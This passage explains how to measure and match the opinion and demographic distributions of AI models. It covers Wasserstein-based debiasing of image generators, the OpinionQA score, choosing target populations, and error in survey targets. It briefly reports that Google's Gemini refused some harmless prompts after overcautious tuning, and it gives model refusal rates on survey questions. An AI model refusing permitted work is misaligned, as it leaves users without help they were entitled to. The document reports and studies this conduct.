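The age experiment is closer to matching a poll because its target was unequal, with 75 percent young people and 25 percent old, divided at about age 40. The trained model showed older people in 24.8 percent of images. The original model's average was already fairly close, at 20.2 percent, but the share varied widely between occupations. Training cut the standard deviation across occupations from 26 percentage points to 9. Shen and co-authors also set the age target within each combination of gender and race, since otherwise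 the model could have met it by making all the young people white women and all the old people Black men.

The training made some faces and cartoons look less natural. Retraining the part of the model that forms the image sometimes produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but that looked like the other to a person, so the researchers recommend retraining the part that interprets the prompt instead. Because the classifier uses fixed categories, the method does nothing for people with non-binary or mixed identities.

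Several newer methods leave the model unchanged and steer each batch of images during generation. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) keeps the assignment step but uses fixed quotas and repeats the assignment each time the model removes noise. A developer describes the groups in words and doesn't need labelled images. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the earlier fine-tuning method came closer to gender balance but produced considerably worse images. *Debias Anything* can't easily produce images that the model rarely makes, such as male nurses.

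Generators can also match a target mix without optimal transport. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) minimize KL divergence instead. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt, usually towards equal shares. *FairFlow* (2026) still finds a trade-off between balance and fidelity on newer image models.

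None of these methods determines what the mix should be. As d'Audiffret and co-authors point out, a tool that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users are around the world and probably don't want to see only one ethnicity when they ask for football players. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts that specify a person's race or a historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

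Google's tuning of its image generator was not a transport method. Google's account mentions neither a target distribution nor a distance, and doesn't explain how the tuning worked. But a developer using a transport method could make the same mistake by applying a target to the wrong prompts. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, images of people began to return in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying users writing in English.

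One way to avoid the problem is to decide in advance which prompts the method should cover. Demir and co-authors worked with experts on rules for labelling each pair of prompts by whether the responses should be the same, should differ, or could do either. They trained for equal treatment only on the first kind of pair, and acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable judgements. A developer matching opinions would need a similar rule. If a user asks what Republicans think about education spending, an answer based on the whole public's views is wrong, just as an image of a specific historical scene is wrong if it shows a random range of people.

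### What carries over to opinions

The assignment step could work on survey answers with few changes. The batch would be a model's answers to one question, and the labels would come from a poll. The ground metric would need to change because the answers to the education question have an order, whereas any two categories in the image study are equally far apart. Retraining suits a chatbot better than quotas, because a quota only works across a batch and each user usually sees one answer.

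Less of the sentiment study carries over, because its training aims to make a model respond alike when the group in the prompt changes. For a model that portrays Democrats and Republicans, this has the same drawback as parity. But the computation that kept W1 out of that training is less of an obstacle now, since Demir and co-authors already generate several responses to each prompt during theirs.

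The classifier is the hardest part to replace. Tone is fairly easy to score. In the sentiment study, even a simple count of positive and negative words had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, and the best classifier reached 0.79. But a sentence can be positive in tone and still oppose a plan, as in "It's wonderful that the council rejected the car-free streets." A reward model doesn't measure stance either, because it scores the quality of a response, and two well-written answers can take opposite sides. Matching opinions in free text would also require a distance between any two opinions, which a sentiment score does not provide.

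Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, since the letter the model chooses is its opinion. But good results on them may not extend to longer responses. Demir and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to give each possible next token the same probability whichever group the prompt names. The trained model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of bias, but it still inserted remarks about the person's race or gender in longer responses.

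## The OpinionQA score: how far apart two answers are

A multiple-choice answer shows which position a model picked, but not how far that position is from the one people hold. Many researchers measure that distance with a convention from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

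### How the score works

The score builds on the normalized distance, which is W1 divided by its maximum. With the answers numbered in order, Santurkar and colleagues subtract this distance from 1 and average over all the questions:

alignment = average of [1 − W1 / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers to a question. A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question, and 0 means that the model and the people are at opposite ends of the answer scale on every question. On the education question alone, a model that always answers "a top priority" has a normalized distance of 0.21, so it scores 0.79.

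The researchers chose W1 because, unlike total variation and KL divergence, it gives partial credit for near misses.

Some questions have a hedging answer that pollsters list last, although it doesn't belong at the end of the scale. If the answers are "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the researchers place them at 1, 2 and 1.5. This placement makes sense, but the formula still divides by 2 because there are three answers, even though no two are more than 1 apart. A model that answers "very good" when everyone answers "very bad" therefore scores 0.5 instead of 0.

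The first results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have long since replaced the nine tested, which came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any of the models was. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-003, on human feedback, and it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. The score has long outlasted those models, even though Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to optimize for it indiscriminately.

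### One divided public, three rankings

Suppose half the public answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. The table compares three simple models with this target. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| What the model does | Total variation | W1 | Squared W2 | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
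| Picks all five answers equally often | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Total variation measures only how much probability is on the wrong answer. A model that always answers 1 does best because it matches half the public, even though it never expresses the other half's view. A model that always answers 3 matches nobody, so it gets the worst possible result.

W1 gives these two models the same score. Everyone in the public is two steps from answer 3. Half the public is zero steps from answer 1 and the other half is four steps away, which also averages two. A model that always gives the same answer gets a W1 of 2 whichever of the five answers it gives, so a model that agrees with half the public scores the same as one that takes a middle position nobody holds.

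Squaring the distances breaks the tie in favour of the middle answer. Four steps count as 16 and two steps as 4, so the average squared distance is 8 for always answering 1 and 4 for always answering 3. For the same reason, the W2 barycenter made a divided public look moderate.

The model that picks at random does best on both W1 and squared W2, although 60 percent of its answers are ones that nobody in the public gave. Much of its probability mass is on or next to an answer that people did give, so that mass doesn't have far to move. Only total variation ranks it below the model that always takes one side.

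The right ranking depends on what the model is for. Always answering 3 gives a pollster the correct average but would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the public is divided. Reporting several numbers shows both the correct average and the missing division. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the error in the mean, the error in the standard deviation and a normalized Wasserstein distance separately. In the example, always answering 3 gets the mean right and the standard deviation wrong by 2, while always answering 1 gets both wrong by 2.

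*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a blend, half Wasserstein distance and half Jensen–Shannon distance. Jensen–Shannon is related to KL divergence but compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is always finite. It ignores the order of the answers. A blend like this would rank always answering 1 above always answering 3, because both have the same W1 but Jensen–Shannon is lower for the model that matches half the public. That may be a reasonable choice, but readers can't see it from the blended score alone.

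### Equal steps

Numbering the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 treats the steps between consecutive answers as equal. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) states this assumption. It compares ten commercial models with about 50,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, using a similar score for each person.

W1 also works with steps of unequal length. A researcher multiplies the gap between the two cumulative shares at each border by the length of that step. On the education question with equal steps, a model that always answers "an important, but not a top priority" has a W1 of 0.70, which is better than the 0.88 for a model that picks at random. If the step between "a top priority" and "an important, but not a top priority" counts double, because politicians mostly act on top priorities, the distances become 1.24 and 1.16, and the random model scores better.

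If a model gives the same answer every time, the answer with the lowest W1 is the public's median, regardless of the spacing between answers. Spacing matters for models whose answers vary, as distributional pluralism requires.

### Answers without an order

For some questions, no spacing between the answers makes sense. If a poll asks which party people voted for, numbering the parties alphabetically would produce a distance that depends on their names. Researchers usually use a different measure for such questions. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses W1 for OpinionQA but Jensen–Shannon distance for an international collection whose answers often have no order. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses W1 for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones. This is reasonable for each question, but it means that results from different measures can't sensibly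 be averaged together or compared directly.

"Don't know" is harder to handle because it often appears alongside ordered answers. One OpinionQA question asks whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume. The answers run from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". Placing "not sure" in the middle would count people without an opinion as moderates, while leaving it out would ignore that they took part.

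Leaving out "don't know" answers can hide a serious error. Suppose 40 percent of people answer 1, 40 percent answer 5 and 20 percent don't know. If the researcher drops the "don't know" group and rescales, the public is split evenly between 1 and 5. A model that gives each of those answers half the time then gets a perfect score of 1, even though it never answers "don't know".

Optimal transport can keep "don't know" by giving it its own distance from every other answer. On a five-point scale, that distance must be at least 2, or going from 1 to 5 through "don't know" would be shorter than going directly. With a distance of 2, the model in the example has a W1 of 0.4 and scores 0.9 instead of 1. With a distance of 4, which penalizes false certainty as much as taking the opposite side, it scores 0.8. The researcher still has to choose the distance, but readers can see the choice and dispute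 it.

### Refusals

OpinionQA leaves the "refused" option out of the score because its place on the scale is unclear. In the 2023 comparison, people refused about 1.5 percent of the time, while the models' refusal rates ranged from 1.8 to 21 percent.

Refusal rates still vary widely between models, from 0.8 percent for Mistral's large model to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 when Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 also had the highest alignment score, which covers only the answers it gave.

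To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model had not answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were among the questions that people most often left blank. Dropping refusals therefore tends to remove contested questions, where the match between models and people matters most.

Measures that ignore the order of answers can include refusals, because they don't require each answer to have a position on the scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* counts "refused" as one more answer when it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance. The drawback is that this distance also ignores the order of the other answers.

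### Why Mongolia ranked second

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used the OpinionQA score in *Speak vs. Know* to compare the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They asked the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Mongolia had the second-highest score, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

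The prompt did not mention Mongolia or any other country. The model gave one set of percentages for each question, and the researchers compared it with all 66 populations, so the ranking depended only on how the populations' answers differed. The model's percentages were close to uniform, meaning nearly equal for every answer, and so were the percentages of Mongolians who chose each answer.

A uniform distribution does well on this score. Even if everyone polled is at one end of the scale, uniform answers are on average only half the maximum distance away, so they never score below 0.5, whereas a model that always picks one end can score 0. Liu and colleagues calculated the uniform distribution's score for three of the countries. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the model closed.

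| | Model's score | Uniform answers' score | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46 percent |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18 percent |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7 percent |

The United States and Mongolia have almost the same raw score, but the model's score beats that of uniform answers by a much larger margin for the United States. When Liu and colleagues shifted the model's percentages towards its own most likely answer, Mongolia fell to tenth place. They do not rule out that the model's opinions really are close to Mongolians'.

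Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had already found the same pattern in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, for which they put 25 questions from an American census survey to 43 models. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models' responses were almost uniform, so models appeared to represent best whichever group had the most evenly spread answers.

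Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this on OpinionQA's own surveys too, which casts doubt on some of the 2023 results. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers were the closest to uniform among the income, ideology and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least uniform answers in their categories. The differences in how well the models seemed to represent each group may therefore partly reflect how close to uniform the group's answers were.

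### What a high score proves

A high score means that the model's answers are, on average, close to the population's on the chosen scale, but the model may have learned nothing about that population. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues more broadly that judging whether a distance is large or small requires a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

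Uniform answers are a useful lower baseline. For an upper baseline, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) splits a human sample in half and measures the distance between the halves, since even a perfect simulation would differ from a sample by that much. On a questionnaire about whether the world is just, the halves were 0.05 apart. The models' answers were 0.19 from the humans' on average, but the distance depended heavily on how the researcher set up the model. For the middle 95 percent of set-ups, it ranged from 0.04, as close as another group of people, to 0.36, about seven times the distance between the halves. A score from one set-up is therefore weak evidence, especially if the researcher tried several and reported the best.

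An average over many questions can also hide a subject on which the model does badly. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini's OpinionQA score was 95.2 percent on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2 percent on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were 94.6 and 89.9 percent.

The researchers also reported Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. Both ignore the order of the answers, and neither shows the same drop. For GPT-4o-mini on religious questions, Jensen–Shannon improved by 0.004 and Hellinger worsened by 0.008, on scales from 0 to 1. For Gemini, Jensen–Shannon improved by 0.018 and Hellinger by 0.019.

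Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently misrepresent religious opinion, but on these figures that conclusion depends on W1. One possible explanation is that the models put about as much mass on wrong answers as before, but further from the right ones, which would be a real failure. Another is that the religious questions had fewer answers, which would make each step a larger part of the maximum. In that case the result would be an artefact of dividing by N − 1. Publishing the distances by number of answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

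Two measures that ignore order can also disagree. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 about religion in Sinhala instead of English, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but its Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Whether someone recommended asking in the local language would therefore depend on which measure they saw.

### Distances between words

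Free text has no numbered answers to define the ground metric, so the metric usually comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a word or text. Words with similar meanings should get similar lists, so the distance between two words' lists can serve as the distance that mass has to move between those words.

In *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) use this idea when training a model on human preferences. In such training, a reward model scores the responses, and a penalty stops the model from drifting too far from a reference model, a copy of it saved before this training began. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for each token separately.

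Suppose a reference model and a new model each label a picture of a small cat. If the reference model outputs "cat", an output of "kitten" from the new model is much closer in meaning than "table". KL divergence is infinite in both cases if the two models' probabilities don't overlap, but a Wasserstein distance based on embeddings is small for "kitten" and large for "table".

The method works in three steps each time the model chooses a token:

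1. It takes the distance between the reference model's embeddings of two tokens as the cost of moving probability from one to the other.
2. It finds an approximately cheapest coupling between the two models' probabilities. Starting from a table based on these costs, it rescales the rows and columns in turn until they add up to the right totals.
3. The solution gives every token a price, which is roughly how much the distance would grow if the model made that token slightly more likely. The training subtracts this price, multiplied by a constant, from the reward.

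A full table would have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most likely tokens from each model. With these limits, training takes only 2.5 percent longer than with KL divergence.

They trained the small model Gemma-2B with each penalty and had GPT-4 compare the results. GPT-4 rated the Wasserstein version higher than the KL version in 61 percent of comparisons for summaries and 62 percent for dialogue. With the larger Gemma-7B, the figure for summaries was only 53 percent, so the advantage may shrink as models grow.

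None of these tests involved opinions. The penalty measures how far a model has moved from an earlier version of itself, whereas a training loss that uses W1 to match survey answers measures how far the model is from a population. The method does show that transport between whole vocabularies is computationally feasible. Whether it would help with opinions depends on whether embeddings put opposite views far apart.

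### Do embeddings separate opposite opinions?

There is good reason to expect that they don't. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar embeddings. Models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a statement and its negation appear in similar contexts. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) cites the same weakness for antonyms, which would include pairs like "support" and "oppose".

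This problem arises in argument search. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tests whether embedding models can find arguments on a requested side of a claim. The main difficulty is telling them apart from opposing arguments, because both repeat much of the claim's wording.

However, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that reversing a sentence usually moved its embedding further than restating it did, once the amount of shared wording was the same. Without that control, a comparison confuses a change of meaning with a change of wording, because people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it in mostly new words. Embeddings do reflect which side a text is on, but in ordinary writing the wording can have a larger effect.

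A ground metric has to work on ordinary writing. Suppose every resident of a city says "the city should expand its car-free streets". One model always says "the city should not expand its car-free streets", and another always says "pedestrians deserve more room downtown". If their embedding distances from the residents' sentence are 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, the model that contradicts everyone gets the lower, and therefore better, Wasserstein distance (W1), even though W1 is supposed to give credit for answers close in meaning to the population's.

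One remedy is to retrain the embeddings on pairs of opposing texts, as several projects listed in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* have done. Another is to avoid embeddings and sort each response into one of the survey's answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* does this with open-ended responses, then scores them exactly like multiple-choice ones. This restores a scale with a known order but loses any view missing from the survey's answers. Some texts, such as product reviews with star ratings, come with their own scale, so the distance between two ratings can stand in for the distance between two opinions.

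## Choosing the target: whose opinions, and in what proportions

A distance only measures how far a model is from a target that somebody has chosen. A model isn't neutral just because nobody chose a target for it. Wightman and colleagues found that the answers of ten commercial models were, on average, closer to those of Europeans with more education and higher incomes. Of the social groups they compared, Muslims were the furthest from the models, about 0.05 below Protestants on an alignment scale from 0 to 1.

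A developer who wants a different result has to decide whose opinions count and how much. Even with a simple choice, such as the people of Belgium, the developer has to estimate the target if nobody has polled Belgians on the question.

### Estimating a country's opinions from its groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, describe a system that estimates how a country would answer a question without using any survey answers. It works in three steps:

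1. The system divides the population into groups. It always uses age and gender, and a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question. The system lists every combination, estimates each one's share of the population from public statistics, and drops those that a language model judges implausible.
2. For each remaining group, a language model writes a short biography of a typical member, then one to three different opinions that such a person might hold.
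3. A language model answers the question from each of these perspectives, and the system records the probability of every answer. It averages the results within each group and then across groups.

One question was whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. For Belgium, the system produced 29 groups. One was working-age Christian men with higher education, whose typical member was Pieter, a software engineer in Brussels. In one perspective, Pieter thinks Germany ignores smaller countries, and in another he thinks its influence is about right.

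The researchers compared their system with Modular Pluralism, which uses several language models, each trained on texts from one community, such as left-leaning news or right-leaning Reddit forums. Modular Pluralism averages the models' answer probabilities, giving each model equal weight. The test used 2,088 questions from international polls and covered 131 countries.

The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the people's distribution P and the model's distribution Q,

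JS distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], with M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL is the KL divergence, and M is the average of the two distributions. Without the square root, the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no answers in common. The table shows the average over all questions and countries.

| Model giving the answers | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, population weights | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
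|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Across these four models, the new system's distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than Modular Pluralism's, both on the full test and on a subset of its questions about health and the environment. These percentages depend on the measure used. On a single question, a 26.4 percent lower distance means a 46 percent lower divergence.

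The remaining error is large. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. A model that splits 93 to 7 has a distance of about 0.35, close to Modular Pluralism's average with Qwen2.5. A model that splits 85 to 15 has a distance of 0.27, close to the new system's average.

Most of the improvement came from including several perspectives within each group. When the researchers allowed only one perspective per group, the distance with Qwen2.5 rose to 0.385, hardly better than asking the model directly. When they kept several perspectives but dropped the demographic groups, the distance rose only to 0.306. With Mistral, the system also did slightly better than Modular Pluralism on questions where more than 60 percent of people agreed, so it isn't simply making every answer more even.

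### Combinations that multiplication misses

For most countries, public statistics give the share of people with a degree and the share who are Muslim, but not the share who are both. The system therefore multiplies:

group's share = share of its age and gender × share of its education level × share of its religion

Multiplying the shares of individual traits gives the correct share for each combination only if the traits are unrelated. Suppose half of a country's people are rural and half are religious. Multiplication puts 25 percent of people in each of the four combinations. If religious people mostly live in the countryside, the true figures might be 40 percent rural and religious, 40 percent urban and secular, and 10 percent in each of the other two. If everyone in the rural religious group supports a policy and no one else does, the system estimates 25 percent support instead of 40,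 even if it portrays every group perfectly.

The education shares also describe only adults aged 25 to 64, but the system applies them to people over 65 too.

The plausibility check is meant to remove combinations of traits that multiplication wrongly includes, but it can also remove combinations that real people have. In the Belgian example, it dropped all Muslims with higher education and all Muslims over 65. Going by the published weights, Muslims made up 5.9 percent of the population before the check and 2.5 percent after it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can exclude real minority groups. A census that counts people by several traits at once would avoid both problems, but few such counts are comparable across countries.

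### Why equal weights did best

The researchers tried three ways of combining the groups: weighting them by population, weighting them equally, and weighting each by one minus its population share, which gives smaller groups more weight. Equal weights did best overall, but only slightly better than population weights. The third method gave almost the same results as equal weights because, with dozens of groups, its weights are all close to one.

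Equal weights clearly misrepresent Belgium's population. They make the four remaining Muslim groups 14 percent of the total instead of 2.5 percent. The smallest of the 29 groups has about 0.016 percent of the population but gets 3.4 percent of the weight.

Wu and colleagues suggest that equal weights did better because the system made larger errors on larger groups. In poorer countries, the error for the largest third of groups was 13.8 percent higher than for the smallest third. However, they measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, not the group's own. If a large group really disagrees with the rest of the country, the system is therefore marked wrong even when it portrays that group correctly.

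The result of equal weighting also depends on how researchers define the groups. Suppose all religious people in a country support a policy and all secular people oppose it. With these two groups, estimated support is 50 percent. If a researcher splits the religious group into Catholics and Protestants, the estimate rises to 67 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this effect, and Demographic Pluralism says that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. Equal weighting did well on prediction error in that paper's test, but this doesn't show that each group deserves an equal say.

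### Whose opinions should count

If a model should match a population's opinions, the most familiar choice of population is a nation. *KorNAT* (2024) proposes "national alignment", under which a model should reflect the general opinions of a country's citizens and know facts specific to that country. It surveyed 6,174 Koreans to measure those opinions. Only two of the seven models it tested exceeded its reference score for social values.

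There is evidence that country matters apart from social traits. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how closely each European respondent's answers matched a model's. Country of residence explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as 15 social traits explained together, or more. Giving every country's sample the same social mix hardly changed the differences between countries. But country and social traits combined never explained more than 43 percent of the variation, so even with a national target, much of the disagreement remains within the country.

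No single country's population is the obvious target for a chatbot used around the world. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that everyone a system affects should ideally count, and that developers who cannot ask everyone should ask a representative group. For a system with worldwide effects, this suggests using the world's population as the target. If each person counted equally, India and China together would make up more than a third of it.

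For a narrower product, the people most directly affected are its users or, for a shopping assistant, perhaps the people who review the products. But users are rarely the only people with a stake. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities also have preferences about it, such as covering both public and private institutions. A target based only on current users also leaves out people who stopped using the product because the model ignored their views.

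Giving every group the same weight keeps large groups from dominating the target. This extends the reasoning of Wightman and colleagues, who chose not to weight countries by population because they did not want large countries to drive their results. Another reason to depart from population shares, given in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), is that inequality shapes the opinions people express, so copying their distribution can reproduce existing exclusions. The drawback of equal weights is that one person in a small group counts as much as many people in a large one, so the result no longer estimates what the population thinks. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to say whether they are estimating opinion or deliberately changing it.

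Another approach does not define groups in advance. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that demographic traits explain only part of people's disagreement and that very small groups provide too little data. They train several reward models, each representing a consistent set of preferences. If 70 percent of annotators (the people who compare responses for training) prefer one response to another, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher. A developer can then train one language model on each reward model and choose among the language models at random, in proportion to the reward models' weights. The developer still has to choose a population, because the target is now the opinions of whoever did the annotating.

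### Opinion after deliberation

All these targets use the opinions people already hold. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) argue for using the opinions people reach after careful discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with competing views, and then answers again. The researchers argue that people can accept this process without first agreeing on what its results should be. Participants also learn more about the subject and change their minds for reasons they accept.

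They use these polls to judge how chatbots influence people, not to decide what chatbots should answer. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most about a policy topic and the rest about travel. The policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. But deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap was 0.03 points wider after the conversations, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

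Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match their benchmark. Similar shifts in opinion can have different causes, and a model might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll. The polls also depend on experts to choose the briefing material, and all the data come from the United States.

A developer could still use the answers people give after deliberation as the target distribution. That target might suit a model that helps people think through a policy, but it would mislead someone who wants to predict an election, because most voters haven't spent days discussing the issues with experts.

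### Errors that cancel

A model can match the overall opinions of the population a developer has chosen and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, one with 80 percent support for option A and the other with 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50 percent exactly.

Errors can mostly cancel even when the groups differ in size. If the first group makes up 60 percent of the population, the true share for option A is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent. The model gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 percent. The overall error is only 12 points, although the error within each group is 60 points.

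This may not matter to someone forecasting a referendum, who only needs the total, but it matters a great deal if a charity uses the same model to find out what a minority thinks.

Wu and colleagues checked their system for this problem by going back to individual survey responses, from which they could reconstruct the real answers for 79 percent of their groups. With Qwen2.5, the average Jensen–Shannon distance in the countries they could check was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for groups. Some group errors probably cancel, though part of the difference may come from chance variation in small samples. Questions that matched well for a country also tended to match well for its groups, with a correlation of 0.80.

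### A limit on pleasing every group

Even a perfect model cannot match two groups that disagree if it gives everyone answers from the same distribution. Let A and B be the groups' opinion distributions, M the model's, and W the distance between A and B. Moving mass from A to M and then from M to B is one way of getting from A to B, so it cannot cost less than the cheapest way:

W = distance(A, B) ≤ distance(A, M) + distance(M, B)

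If the model were closer than W/2 to both groups, the right-hand side would be less than W, which is impossible. So at least one group is W/2 or more away. Democrats and Republicans are 30 points apart on the education question, so any single figure for both must be off by at least 15 points for one party. With more than two groups, the largest error is at least half the distance between the two groups that are furthest apart.

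The argument works for W1, W2, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance. It doesn't work for KL divergence or squared W2 because those can violate the triangle inequality, meaning the sum of the two steps through an intermediate distribution can be smaller than the direct value.

Under W1 and total variation, an even mixture of two groups whose opinions are a distance W apart is exactly W/2 from each. No other target leaves the worse-served group closer to the model, which supports equal weights when there are only two groups. If the mixture is instead weighted by population and the majority makes up 90 percent, it is 0.1 × W from the majority and 0.9 × W from the minority. The argument for equal weights fails if someone splits one of the groups, since the other group's weight then falls from a half to a third.

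Many very different distributions can reach the limit. Suppose everyone in one group answers 1 on a five-point scale and everyone in the other answers 5. The table compares an even mixture of the groups with a model that always answers 3, which is the groups' W2 barycenter.

| Measure | Distance between the groups | Lowest possible limit (W/2) | Even mixture, from each group | Always 3, from each group |
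|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W2 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

As with the earlier barycenter, W1 does not distinguish between the two. The W1 distance from the group at 1 is the model's average answer minus 1, so any distribution with an average of 3 does equally well, including a uniform distribution over the five answers.

Always answering 3 scores better than the mixture under W2. The squared W2 distance is the squared difference between the model's average and the group's answer, plus the variance of the model's answers, so any variety in those answers adds to the distance. The mixture scores better under total variation, because nobody in either group answers 3. W2 is therefore a poor choice here for a developer who wants to show the disagreement, even though the same limit applies to all three measures.

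The limit applies only to a model with one output distribution for everyone. A model that answers as a Democrat or a Republican on request can in principle match both groups. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about steering a model towards groups that disagree.

### Errors in the target itself

A poll only estimates the target, though the discussion so far has treated it as exact. If half of a population supports a policy, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 people. Dividing that sample into 32 groups, the average number in Demographic Pluralism, leaves about 31 people in each and raises the margin to about 18 points, which can easily be larger than the difference between two models.

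Chance variation also makes models look worse than they are. Halpern and colleagues show that measuring a model against a limited number of annotators gives a biased estimate of its error. If the true share is p and a researcher asks n people, the expected squared error is too high by

p(1 − p)/n

If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, sampling only three annotators adds 0.083 to a model's expected squared error. A perfect model would then appear to be off by about 29 percentage points, compared with 5 points if there were 100 annotators. Researchers can make estimates for small groups more stable by using data from similar groups, but this assumes that the groups really are similar.

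Survey weights correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in a sample, but they make the estimate less precise. Suppose young people make up 20 percent of a population but only 10 percent of a sample of 1,000, and that 80 percent of them support a policy, against 40 percent of everyone else. The unweighted result is 44 percent support. Giving each young person a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight slightly below 1 produces the correct figure of 48 percent. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 900 unweighted responses. Weighting also cannot correct for differences in opinion between young people who answer polls and those who don't.

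Wu and Bodhwani note that in comparisons between countries, differences in translation or in how pollsters collect answers can look like differences in opinion. They recommend repeating an analysis with other reasonable weights and groupings to see whether the conclusions hold.

Old survey data is another source of error. The answers used to judge Demographic Pluralism in 2026 come from Pew surveys from 2002 to 2022 and a World Values Survey wave from 2017 to 2022. The education statistics used to build its groups come from a 2023 report. The system can therefore combine recent population statistics with opinions from two decades earlier.

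An outdated target can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose support for a policy has risen from 40 to 55 percent since the last poll. A model that outputs 40 percent gets a perfect score, while one that outputs the current figure appears to be 15 points wrong. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last deliberative poll.

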